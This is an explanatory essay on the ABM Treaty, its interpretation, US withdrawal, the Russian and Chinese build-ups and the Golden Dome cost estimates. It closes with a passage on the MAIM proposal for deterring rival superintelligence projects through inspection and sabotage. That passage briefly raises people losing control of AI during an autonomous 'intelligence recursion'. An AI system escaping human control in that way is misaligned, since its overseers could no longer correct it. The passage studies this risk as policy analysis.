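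The separate statement had a purpose under the traditional reading too. Article V never banned the development of fixed, land-based systems, and the statement restricted the deployment of new systems of that kind, as Nixon had wanted. Holmes and Weinrod replied that the negotiating record did not show clear Soviet agreement. But Gerard Smith and most of his fellow negotiators rejected the broad reading, and so did Senator Sam Nunn, who examined the record in 1987. The administration insisted that the broad reading was legally correct but kept its tests within the traditional one. Clinton formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

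This dispute exposed a weakness in the treaty, because satellites could be used to detect a radar in Siberia but not to resolve a disagreement over what "development" meant.

### Reykjavik

Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They came close to agreeing to halve their strategic arsenals within five years, and talked about eliminating nuclear weapons within ten. Gorbachev would agree only if the United States kept its work on space weapons inside the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused because he thought this would kill SDI, and the meeting ended without a deal.

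For weapons in space, the condition was close to what the traditional reading of the treaty already required. Accepting it might not have meant giving up much, either. According to Podvig, a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had told the Soviet defence industry that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Simpler interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it were closer to being ready, so the Americans would have lost some useful tests. Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, looked back on the summit in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* and found a history of deception, misunderstandings and missed opportunities.

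American supporters of SDI drew a more positive conclusion. Spring (1991), in *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles*, argued that Reagan's firmness shook Gorbachev, who a few months later stopped tying an agreement on intermediate-range missiles to SDI. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement in December 1987.

### What the Soviet archives show

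Podvig tested this story against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry. The papers show that the first serious Soviet response came in July 1985, when the leadership approved two large research programmes. D-20 covered ground-based defences, and SK-1000 covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The leadership wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a national shield, but did not commit to building one.

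Fear of SDI was only one reason for these programmes. Soviet design bureaus had been working on many of the projects since the 1970s and used SDI to get more money for them. SK-1000 even included ordinary communications satellites and the Mir space station. The officials who worried that defences would be destabilising had little influence on the decision.

One project, Skif, aimed to put an anti-satellite laser in orbit. Its managers rushed to launch a test spacecraft without a working laser. After Reykjavik, political leaders saw that testing weapons in space would embarrass them while they were asking the Americans not to, so the state commission cancelled most of the experiments in February 1987. The spacecraft was launched on 15 May, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. Work on the next spacecraft had stopped by September.

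By then the Soviets had moved to cheaper ways of defeating a shield. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures, and the military presented its plans in July 1987. The plans included engines that would burn out sooner, coatings to absorb a laser's heat, and missiles that rotated so that no spot would be heated for long. In one design, a heavy SS-18 would have carried eight separate second stages, giving the defence many more targets early in the flight. Other projects were meant to attack the satellites the shield depended on. Most of these ideas used proven technology.

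Podvig finds no evidence that these projects added substantially to the burden on the Soviet economy, since most were old or never got past the design stage. In his account, SDI made arms reductions harder because Soviet leaders thought they could not cut their missiles while the United States might deploy a missile shield. They went ahead with reductions once they were confident in their countermeasures.

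The dates fit this last claim only partly. Gorbachev separated negotiations on intermediate-range missiles from SDI in February 1987, five months before the military presented its countermeasures. Engineers had been working on some of them since 1984, so he may already have known enough about them to make that decision. He was also hearing political arguments for the change, including from the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who that month called SDI a "Maginot line in space". Reagan's refusal may have persuaded Gorbachev that waiting was pointless, as Spring believed. But Kataev's papers show no sign that the Soviets ever considered trading their strategic missiles for limits on SDI, or that they gave up on large missiles because a shield might make them useless.

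The archives also offer evidence of what would have happened without the treaty. According to Podvig, the Soviets brought one anti-satellite system from the July 1987 package into service, in April 1991. They carried out none of the measures for their missiles, mainly because they had planned those in case the United States left the ABM Treaty or talks on strategic weapons failed. New missiles were not due until the mid-1990s anyway, so this doesn't prove that the treaty held them back. Still, these internal plans are better evidence than public warnings. McNamara had expected the Soviet Union to answer a shield with many more missiles, but the 1987 plans relied more on making each missile harder to stop and the shield easier to destroy.

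### Schelling's complaint

In the winter of 1985 Thomas Schelling, whose ideas had helped inspire the treaty, published "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013) quotes him calling the ABM Treaty "not merely the high point but the end point of successful arms control". He thought the treaty was right on the main point, that restraint based on shared vulnerability was a healthier foundation for peace than each country's efforts to defend itself.

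He argued that after 1972 negotiators became preoccupied with the number of weapons and lost interest in what the weapons could do. He saw no good reason to prefer a smaller arsenal except to save money. He wanted reliable retaliatory weapons that could survive a first strike but were not useful for launching one.

The figures for land-based missiles support him. The United States had 1,054 of them in both 1972 and 1979, while the number of warheads on Soviet land-based missiles rose from 1,547 to 4,186. That raised the number of Soviet warheads available for each American silo from about 1.5 to 4. An agreement that fixed the number of launchers had also fixed the number of targets, while the warheads that could attack them multiplied. Cameron points out that Schelling recognised this.

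Schelling's remedy assumed that governments wanted stability from arms control. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that American leaders also had to convince allies such as West Germany that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. New and more accurate missiles made that promise more believable, which gave the allies less reason to build their own bombs. If this is right, the technology Schelling deplored helped discourage the spread of nuclear weapons, although it is difficult to say how many accurate warheads were needed to reassure West Germany.

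### Thirty years without a nuclear war

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, did not fight a nuclear war while the treaty was in force. This is evidence that the danger was not extremely high. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for thirty years would have been only about 4 percent.

Thirty years without nuclear war is only weak evidence that the treaty reduced the risk. Suppose the treaty cut the yearly chance of war from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of thirty years of peace would then be 74 percent with the treaty and 55 percent without it. Someone who initially thought the treaty was as likely as not to have had this effect should end up only about 58 percent confident that it did, even though halving the risk would be an enormous achievement.

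The years before the treaty are not a useful comparison, because the superpowers avoided nuclear war then too, and neither had a shield that could have stopped a large attack. Historians therefore have no period to study in which two heavily armed rivals had strong but imperfect shields, the situation the treaty's supporters feared.

Two false alarms also tested mutual vulnerability. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack, and in September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. Officers on both sides judged the alarms to be false. It probably helped that neither country expected to lose all its forces in a first strike, but both outcomes also depended on individuals making good decisions in a few minutes. If Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer in 1983, had known that the United States had a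 partial shield, he might have felt more pressure to treat the warning as real. He might equally have reasoned, as he did, that five missiles were too few for a real American attack.

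## What has happened since the United States left the treaty?

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He offered two reasons in a speech that morning (The White House, *President Discusses National Missile Defense*, 2001). He said the greatest threats now came from terrorists and from hostile states seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that the treaty hindered defences against their missiles. He also said Russia was no longer an enemy, so the two countries did not need to keep the peace by threatening to destroy each other.

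In its formal notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited the spread of long-range missiles and weapons of mass destruction. It concluded that it had to defend its territory, its forces abroad and its allies.

Supporters of missile defence also worried about accidental launches. Bush did not mention these in his announcement, but in 1999 Congress had passed a law committing the United States to a defence against limited attacks, "whether accidental, unauthorized, or deliberate" (quoted in SIPRI's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear*). In the *Executive Summary* (1998) of his Heritage Foundation paper, Spring had argued that the treaty made accidental launches from Russia or China more dangerous.

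### The case for leaving

Bush made his fullest argument in a May 2001 speech, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *President Bush’s Speech on Nuclear Strategy*. He argued that if Saddam Hussein had been capable of nuclear blackmail when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, other countries might not have dared to drive him out. Bush thought some rulers cared too little about their own people for the threat of retaliation alone to deter them.

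The arms-race argument has little force against a country like North Korea. McNamara opposed a shield against the Soviet Union because the Soviets could afford to offset it, but he announced one against China, which could not. North Korea in 2002 was poorer still. But Article I of the treaty banned a national shield against any country, and Article V banned the sea-based and airborne systems the Pentagon wanted to try. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, added in an article in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002) that the treaty had kept the United States from sharing missile defenses with its allies.

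A small shield would not have threatened Russia's ability to retaliate, either. If a first strike had destroyed 95% of its roughly 5,000 deployed strategic warheads, Russia would still have had about 250.

Wolfowitz also made a moral argument, writing that the treaty had prevented Americans from defending themselves "in the name of preserving the nuclear balance of terror". Brennan had said much the same in 1969, but the objection was stronger by 2002. A shield that worked against North Korea might save a whole city, and North Korea would have had much more trouble than the Soviet Union adding enough missiles to overwhelm it.

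The day after Bush's speech, Democratic leaders questioned whether the missile threat was urgent, whether an effective shield was feasible, and whether it was true that nuclear weapons could not deter rogue states. They also warned that Russia might stop reducing its arsenal and that China might expand its own. Bush cited the attacks of 11 September in December, but the attacks did not resolve these objections, since the attackers had used airliners and a terrorist group would find it very hard to build an intercontinental missile.

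The weakest part of the case for leaving the treaty is the step from wanting a small shield to having no limits. An amended treaty could have allowed a few dozen interceptors and still ruled out thousands. Bush promised during his campaign to offer Russia amendments, but according to the Arms Control Association his administration never proposed any. In the administration's defence, Russia had refused the amendments President Clinton sought in 2000.

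### Russia's reply

Vladimir Putin responded on television the day the United States announced its withdrawal. In his statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, December 13* (2001), he called the decision mistaken but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long possessed an effective way to overcome missile defences. He proposed that each country cut its arsenal to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. On the basis of this response, Secretary of State Colin Powell told reporters, "There will be no arms race."

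Other Russian officials were more concerned. General Anatoly Kvashnin, chief of the General Staff, said that Russia could solve the military problem but that the decision to withdraw might start a new round of the arms race. Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov said that Russia need not worry, though perhaps other nations should. The Arms Control Association suggests that the official response was also mild because Russia did not expect the United States to deploy a national missile defense soon.

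The American withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have limited each country to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called the announcement more symbolic than substantive. START II had never entered into force, because Russia had made it conditional on the United States approving several agreements related to the ABM Treaty, which it had not done.

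Still, losing START II's MIRV ban mattered, because the crisis argument against shields is strongest when missiles in silos carry several warheads. Without the ban, Russia could keep its old SS-18s longer and put several warheads on its newer missiles, which it later did. The Bush administration did not object. Russia had its own reasons to want the ban gone, since replacing its MIRVs with enough single-warhead missiles to match the United States would have been expensive.

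### Sixteen years of cuts

Three weeks before the exit took effect, Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which committed each country to deploy no more than 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550. When that limit took effect in February 2018, Russia declared 1,444 deployed warheads and the United States 1,350. The real totals were somewhat higher because New START counted each bomber as one warhead. Russia had still cut its deployed force by about two-thirds since 2002.

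The United States put the first interceptors of its missile defense system into silos in Alaska in 2004, and by the end of 2017 it had 44 in Alaska and California. Each interceptor releases a small vehicle that carries no explosive and has to destroy a warhead by hitting it in space. Between 1999 and 2023, the system hit its target in 12 of 21 tests.

That record sounds better if the United States fires several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor has an independent 57 percent chance of hitting, at least one of four will hit 97 percent of the time. But the chances are probably not independent, because a decoy that fools one interceptor is likely to fool the others. And if the United States fires four at each warhead, 44 interceptors can engage only 11 warheads.

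In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) estimate that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades, without showing that any system could intercept even one long-range missile in the conditions of a nuclear attack. They do not expect that, in the next 15 years, the interceptors in Alaska and California will reliably defend against more than a few missiles carrying simple countermeasures.

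The ABM Treaty allowed 100 interceptors at a single site, and the United States built fewer than half that many after leaving it. The new interceptors would still have broken the treaty because of where they were and because they defended the whole country. McNamara's forecasts were about shields with 2,300 to 8,500 interceptors. Because the United States has not built a shield that large, the years after 2002 provide evidence only about the effects of giving up the promise not to build one.

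### Russia's new weapons

On 1 March 2018, less than a month after the New START limit took effect, Putin announced a set of new nuclear weapons. He presented them as a direct response to the American withdrawal (Lamb and Grego, 2026, *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*).

The weapons fit that explanation. Sarmat, a heavy missile, could reach the United States over the South Pole, while American interceptors and most of their supporting radars are positioned for attacks from the north. Avangard, a glider released by a rocket, can change course and flies most of the way inside the atmosphere, too low for interceptors that work in space. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range, and Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to attack coastal cities. Russia tested both in the autumn of 2025. Facini and Stewart (2025), in *We Might Regret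 Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition*, describe those tests as a preview of what rivals will build if the United States pursues an ambitious shield.

The American withdrawal cannot have given Russia the idea for Avangard, though it may have helped keep the project going. Soviet engineers began working on a similar glider in the 1980s, when they were looking for ways around Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, and Putin was already talking about a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon in February 2004. Sarmat replaces the SS-18, which was wearing out and would have needed a successor even if the United States had stayed in the treaty.

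Russia also seems not to have needed any of these weapons to get past 44 interceptors, since it had more than 1,400 deployed warheads. Russian planners may have been thinking about what the American system could become in 20 or 30 years. Or the weapons laboratories may have wanted the work and used the American system to justify it, as Podvig found Soviet design bureaus had done with Reagan's programme.

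### China's build-up

China had much more reason than Russia to worry about a small shield, because in 2002 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. The Pentagon estimated China's whole stockpile at a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and a little over 600 in 2024, and expected more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 researchers studying satellite images found that China was building about 300 new missile silos.

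Even 44 interceptors might have weakened China's ability to retaliate. Suppose China had 100 warheads that could reach the United States, and an American first strike would destroy 90 of them. The United States could then fire four interceptors at each of the 10 survivors. If China had 400 warheads and lost the same share, 40 would survive and about 30 would face no interceptor at all. The Arms Control Association's *Trump's Misguided "Golden Dome" Gambit* argues more generally that a country with a medium-sized arsenal might be unable to retaliate if a missile shield could intercept the warheads that survived a first strike.

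It is hard to tell how much American missile defense has contributed to China's nuclear buildup, because China may have had other reasons to want more warheads. A Chinese general who expected only 10 of 100 warheads to survive an American first strike might well want more even if the United States had no interceptors. American missiles had become more accurate, and relations over Taiwan had worsened. China also had far more money than in 2002, and its leaders may have wanted an arsenal that matched its standing in the world.

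Chinese statements do not establish whether American missile defences caused China's nuclear build-up. Officials in Beijing have objected to those defences since the 1990s, so they did not invent the concern to excuse the build-up. But the government does not publish the size of its arsenal, and says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires. It has therefore never explained why it expanded the arsenal so quickly, or why it did so nearly two decades after the United States left the treaty.

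### Did the predicted arms race come?

One interpretation is that the arms race critics predicted never came. Warhead counts up to 2018 strongly support this, at least for Russia and the United States. Colin Powell, who had said that leaving the treaty would not start an arms race, was right for much longer than his critics expected. The treaty was not the only thing holding back the two arsenals.

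A second reading is that the arms race was delayed. Governments respond to missile defenses they expect to face, and in 2002 Russia did not expect much. New missiles also take a decade or more to develop. On this view, the Russian weapons of 2018 appeared about when they should have. Their design is the best evidence for this reading, because Russia had little use for a torpedo that crosses an ocean unless it doubted that its missiles would always get through American defenses.

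The third reading is that the build-ups had other causes. Russia's relations with the West worsened over NATO's expansion, the 2008 war in Georgia and the 2014 seizure of Crimea. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, his main complaint was Western support for Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026, and since then no agreement has limited American or Russian strategic forces.

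If missile defence had been the main cause of the Russian and Chinese buildups, they should have grown as the shield did and consisted mostly of ways to get past it. The Russian weapons fit the second prediction better than the first. China's silos are weaker evidence, because they would help its missiles survive a first strike with or without a shield. The glider China tested in 2021, which travelled most of the way around the Earth before coming down, looks much more like a response to missile defence.

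The US exit probably helped lead Russia to develop a few expensive weapons and gave China one more reason to expand its arsenal, but most of the growth in weapon numbers had other causes. This judgement could easily change, because nobody outside Moscow and Beijing has seen documents from this period like those Podvig used to study the 1980s.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a far larger defense system, now called Golden Dome. It is meant to defend the country against ballistic and cruise missiles, hypersonic gliders, aircraft and drones from any adversary, including Russia and China. The Atlantic Council points out that this reverses a policy in place since 1999, under which the United States defended itself against small states and relied on deterrence against large ones. Trump promised that the system would be fully operational before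 his term ends in January 2029.

The most ambitious part of Golden Dome is a fleet of satellites carrying interceptors that would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. Hitting them this early would avoid the problem of decoys, which missiles release later. Scoles (2026) notes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that no such system exists yet, although defence companies are competing to build it.

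The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system like the one Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The programme's director has estimated $185 billion over 10 years, according to The Fiscal Times' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Could Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026). The two figures cover different periods and perhaps quite different systems. The Pentagon has not said what it intends to build, so the budget office had to work from the executive order.

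Most of the $1.2 trillion goes on the satellites. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) describes 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, flying so low that air resistance limits them to about five years in orbit. Replacing nearly 1,600 of them every year would cost the United States roughly $35 billion a year, more than twice the $15 billion a year that the White House has requested for the whole programme.

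A rough calculation shows why the fleet must be so large. The defence uses part of the boost phase to detect the launch and decide to fire. Suppose an interceptor then has two minutes left and flies at 5 km per second. It can reach targets up to 600 km away, and a circle of that radius covers about one part in 450 of the Earth's surface. The satellites are always moving, so the United States needs about 450 of them to keep one within reach of any given launch site.

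If the rival then puts one more missile at the same site, and can launch everything at once, the United States needs about 450 more satellites. At $22 million each, that is about $10 billion to counter a single missile, and the satellites wear out in five years. Even an expensive missile costs a small fraction of that. The calculation is crude, and the defence needs fewer extra satellites per missile when the rival's missiles are spread over a wide area, because different satellites can then stop them. But even if the satellites cost a tenth as much, the shield would still fail Nitze's cost test.

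By late 2026 the Golden Dome programme had contracts and test hardware, but its future was uncertain. Congress had approved about $24 billion by May. In August, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (Aerospace America, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had already committed 90% of the available money, and *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (Mullick, 2026) described ground tests by two of the contractors. The same month, the head of the programme warned that it would probably end unless Congress approved more money (*Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*, Aviation Week, 2026).

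In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut deeply into the $17 billion request for Golden Dome in a draft bill. In *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, Lawrence (2026) reported that the committee complained that the programme relied too heavily on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass budget measures without votes from the other party. Republicans will lose their Senate majority in January 2027.

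### Can a useless shield be dangerous?

Lamb and Grego argue that Golden Dome would fail to stop a major attack and would make one more likely. They reason that rivals respond to what a shield may become as well as to what it can do now. A Russian planner facing an official programme with a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars and a stated aim of stopping Russian missiles cannot assume that it will fail. He will ask for more warheads, new kinds of weapon, and ways to destroy the shield's satellites.

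American planners behaved in this way over Tallinn in the 1960s. The Soviet response to Reagan's programme fits Lamb and Grego's argument less well, because the Soviets never carried out the countermeasures they had planned for their missiles. Lamb and Grego themselves note that Russia could rapidly put more warheads on its existing missiles. It could therefore wait until the United States had hundreds of interceptors in orbit. China has fewer spare warheads and would have to start sooner. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that a shield able to stop even a small part of China's force could push Beijing to build beyond its current plans.

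Lamb and Grego's worry about crises depends less on what rivals expect. With only a few minutes to intercept a rising missile, people would have little time to check whether an alarm was real, so they expect decisions to become faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. The satellites would also be obvious targets. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) reported on 5 December 2026 that China had tested a satellite-based weapon. The test is not clearly a response to Golden Dome, because China has been working on ways to destroy satellites since well before the project and blew up one of its own in 2007. But it does suggest that a shield in orbit would have to survive an attack, which was Nitze's other requirement.

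The programme's defenders reply that the arms race has already begun. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* says that Moscow and Beijing have spent years expanding their nuclear forces and their military power in space. Most of China's new silos existed before Trump signed his order, which supports the defenders' argument. But a shield could still make the race worse, because a country that is already building can build more, and Russia has been under no treaty limit since February 2026.

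The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* offers a better argument. It predicts that North Korean and Iranian missiles will become as sophisticated as Russian or Chinese ones, though not as numerous. It also warns that a large power might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States out of a war. A president with no defence against five missiles would have to choose between backing down and starting an exchange that could destroy the country. A shield that stopped those five would give the president another option, but it might also make the president more willing to enter such a confrontation, as in Powell's model.

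### How limited is a limited shield?

Many critics of Golden Dome would accept a smaller system. Brookings' *An Iron Dome for America* agrees with Trump that missile defence technology has improved greatly, but says he will have to scale back his ambitions because Russia or China could fool many kinds of defence or build more weapons. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) adds that the full system would be nearly unaffordable and could cause an arms race without giving the protection it promises.

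A limited shield could still be quite large. Lamb and Grego collect estimates of the attacks that its supporters have in mind:

| Attack | Missiles | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental launch by Russia, China or North Korea | 1 | 5 to 10 |
| Limited strike by Russia or China to coerce the United States | 12 | 60 |
| Unauthorised launch from a Russian submarine | 16 | about 100 |
| Full attack by North Korea | 20 | several on each missile |

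The existing interceptors might in principle be enough to stop the accidental launch, if decoys did not defeat them. Stopping the submarine's roughly 100 warheads would require about 400 interceptors, at four per warhead. Russia could probably tolerate a shield of that size. China might not, because a defence that can stop 100 Russian warheads can also stop 100 Chinese ones, and that could be more than China would have left after a first strike. So the case for a limited system is good for accidents and for North Korea today, but it gets weaker as supporters expect the system to stop larger attacks.

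A limit on missile defenses also has to be believable. After 2002 the United States tried to reassure Russia and China by keeping its defenses small and saying that they were not aimed at either country. Trump's order showed how quickly one president can drop such a policy. The ABM Treaty gave little protection against this, but more than a policy document does, because it required a president to give six months' notice and state a reason before withdrawing.

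### Policy or physical fact?

Twenty-four years after the United States left the treaty, Americans are as exposed to Russian missiles as they ever were. Bush had described vulnerability as something the treaty imposed and the United States could escape by leaving. The Congressional Budget Office thinks that even a $1.2 trillion system would probably fail to stop an all-out attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026). For now, the United States and Russia remain vulnerable to each other because of limits on what engineers can build and governments can afford.

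In 2002 China had about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. A hundred interceptors, with four fired at each warhead, could have engaged 25 warheads. An American government determined to escape vulnerability to China might therefore have had some chance of doing so, at least until China responded. China has since built so many missiles that the United States no longer has that option. American vulnerability to North Korea still depends partly on how much the United States is willing to spend.

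If no shield could have protected American or Soviet cities after 1972, both countries would have remained vulnerable without the ABM Treaty, and any peace that came from mutual vulnerability would have come anyway. In that case, the treaty's only benefit was to keep them from trying to build shields, which would have cost money and might have led to more weapons and alarm.

The treaty restrained the two countries only if they would otherwise have built national missile defenses. By 1972 the Soviets had already given up on a national system, and the US Senate was reluctant to pay for one. After 2002 the United States was free to build a large shield, but for more than two decades it chose not to. Golden Dome is the first real sign that the treaty had been preventing one, and Congress may still stop it because of the cost, which was also why it resisted Safeguard.

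## Should rival states leave their AI projects open to inspection and sabotage?

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments can already disable each other's most dangerous AI projects, and that they should agree to keep it that way. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems. The three Americans called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the popular name for the nuclear standoff that the ABM Treaty had protected.

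An AI project in this sense includes data centres, staff, methods and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

### From fear to restraint

The argument starts from superintelligence, which the three authors define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose the United States is close to building it and China is not. Chinese leaders might fear that the Americans would use it to invent weapons that cancel China's nuclear deterrent, or that they would lose control of it, which could be as bad for China as for the United States. American promises would not reassure them much, because nobody could hold the United States to its word once it was that powerful.

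China therefore threatens to disable the American project before it succeeds. If American leaders believe the threat, they expect a rush to superintelligence to fail, so they hold back or negotiate limits that bind China too. The United States can make the same threat against a Chinese project.

The proposal's defenders most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and that people would be most likely to lose control of AI during one.

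The threatened actions form an escalation ladder. The lowest steps are spying and limited, covert disruption, and the highest are open attacks and wider hostilities. A government that starts low shows that it is serious and gives its rival time to back down. Rivals would discuss the ladder in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

Under MAIM, a country threatens a preventive attack on a project that has not yet hurt anyone, whereas under mutual assured destruction it threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM takes from the ABM Treaty the idea that a defence can be provocative. A fortified data centre would be like a missile shield, because it would take away the rival's means of stopping a bid for dominance.

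### What governments would leave exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty as a precedent and call for "formal understandings" against fortifying AI projects. They also want governments to build large data centres in remote places, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots for the public. But a human inspector who learns how a project works could take its secrets home. The authors suggest instead using AI inspectors that would examine a project on site and report only whether it was following the rules.

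They also suggest off-switches under joint control. If both governments had to agree to use them, one that was cheating could refuse. If either could act alone, it might threaten to switch off the other's data centres in a quarrel over trade or Taiwan.

The proposal would protect model weights against terrorists but not against superpowers, which follows from its argument. Commenting on an article by two critics of the proposal, one defender wrote that stealing the weights is arguably another way to restrain the leading country, because it narrows the gap between the two rivals. If China could copy the best American model, it would have less reason to destroy the data centre that produced it.

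### How likely is it?

In December 2025 the researcher Oscar Delaney reviewed the debate in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* and broke the argument into three premises. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. For simplicity, he assumed that the United States leads and China makes the threats.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% | Chinese nuclear weapons might still deter the United States |
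| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% | China fears retaliation |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | It might carry on in hardened or dispersed data centres |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. If each were ten percentage points higher, the product would be 39 percent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 percent.

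The second premise is also defined awkwardly, because Delaney counts it as true only if attacks actually delay American AI. If deterrence worked perfectly, the United States would never race and China would never need to attack, so the best outcome for MAIM's supporters would not count. Delaney mentions this possibility elsewhere in the review. He considers it a separate question whether the standoff, once it existed, would last for years, because each side would be tempted to cheat if it could not check on the other.

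Whether MAIM is desirable, as opposed to likely, depends according to Delaney on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want AI companies to reach "cybersecurity level 5", the highest level of protection. Strong protection would make it harder for rivals to monitor a project or quietly disable it, and a rival without quiet options might turn to missiles. Someone who prefers the race should want strong cybersecurity and hardened data centres.

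### Can a rival tell what is going on?

A government has to know about a dangerous project before it can stop it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could observe each other well enough. He argues that chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but that progress also comes from better algorithms, which satellite photographs don't show. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had developed it for much less than American companies were spending on theirs.

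Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and that at least a dozen American companies were developing frontier models, some at several sites. Spying also makes matters worse, because an agent measuring a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its methods.

A state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, American analysts might mistake this for a rush to superintelligence and recommend sabotage. If they missed an important new model design, they might do nothing until it was too late.

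A hypothetical example shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Intelligence services detect 90 percent of real bids, but they also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. Only about 32 percent of alarms would then be correct, so a government that acted on every alarm would usually attack a harmless project. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 percent, about 83 percent of alarms would be correct.

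Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least offers inspections and communication to reduce that danger. This is a fair answer to part of the objection, since the two countries would spy on each other's AI projects anyway. But most people now regard an attack on a civilian data centre as outrageous, and Hendrycks and Khoja want that norm to weaken, which would make the same false alarm more likely to end in an attack.

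### Where is the red line?

A rival also has to know what it must not do. David Abecassis's main criticism in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* concerns this requirement. He thinks waiting for fully autonomous AI research means waiting until almost the last moment. The step from permitted work, such as automated programming, to a decisive weapon might be very short, which would make breakout hard to detect.

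AI systems already do some AI research, and their share of the work grows gradually, so a government could expand it a little at a time and never give its rival an obvious reason to act. Moving the line earlier causes other problems. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, so a ban on one would restrict the other. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training, and they often cannot predict what it will be able to do, which would be even harder for a foreign intelligence service.

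Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat works only if the government making it can tell when its rival has crossed the threshold for sabotage, and that may require inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive. No country has yet tested that threat by bringing down the American power grid. Governments could begin with a vague warning about autonomous research and make it more precise as they talked, and a rival would learn from early, mild sabotage that it had gone too far.

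The power grid is a weaker comparison than it looks. If a cyberattack blacked out the eastern United States, everyone would notice within minutes, but an autonomous research programme might run for weeks in a data centre that looked unchanged from outside. A government can be vague about how it will respond, but it still has to find out that something has happened. But Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest a recursion would take months or years. If so, inspectors or spies would have some time to notice it.

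Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at factories for advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. A government can monitor these more easily, and would learn of a violation long before it led to superintelligence. But countries would also have to delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Would sabotage stop a determined rival?

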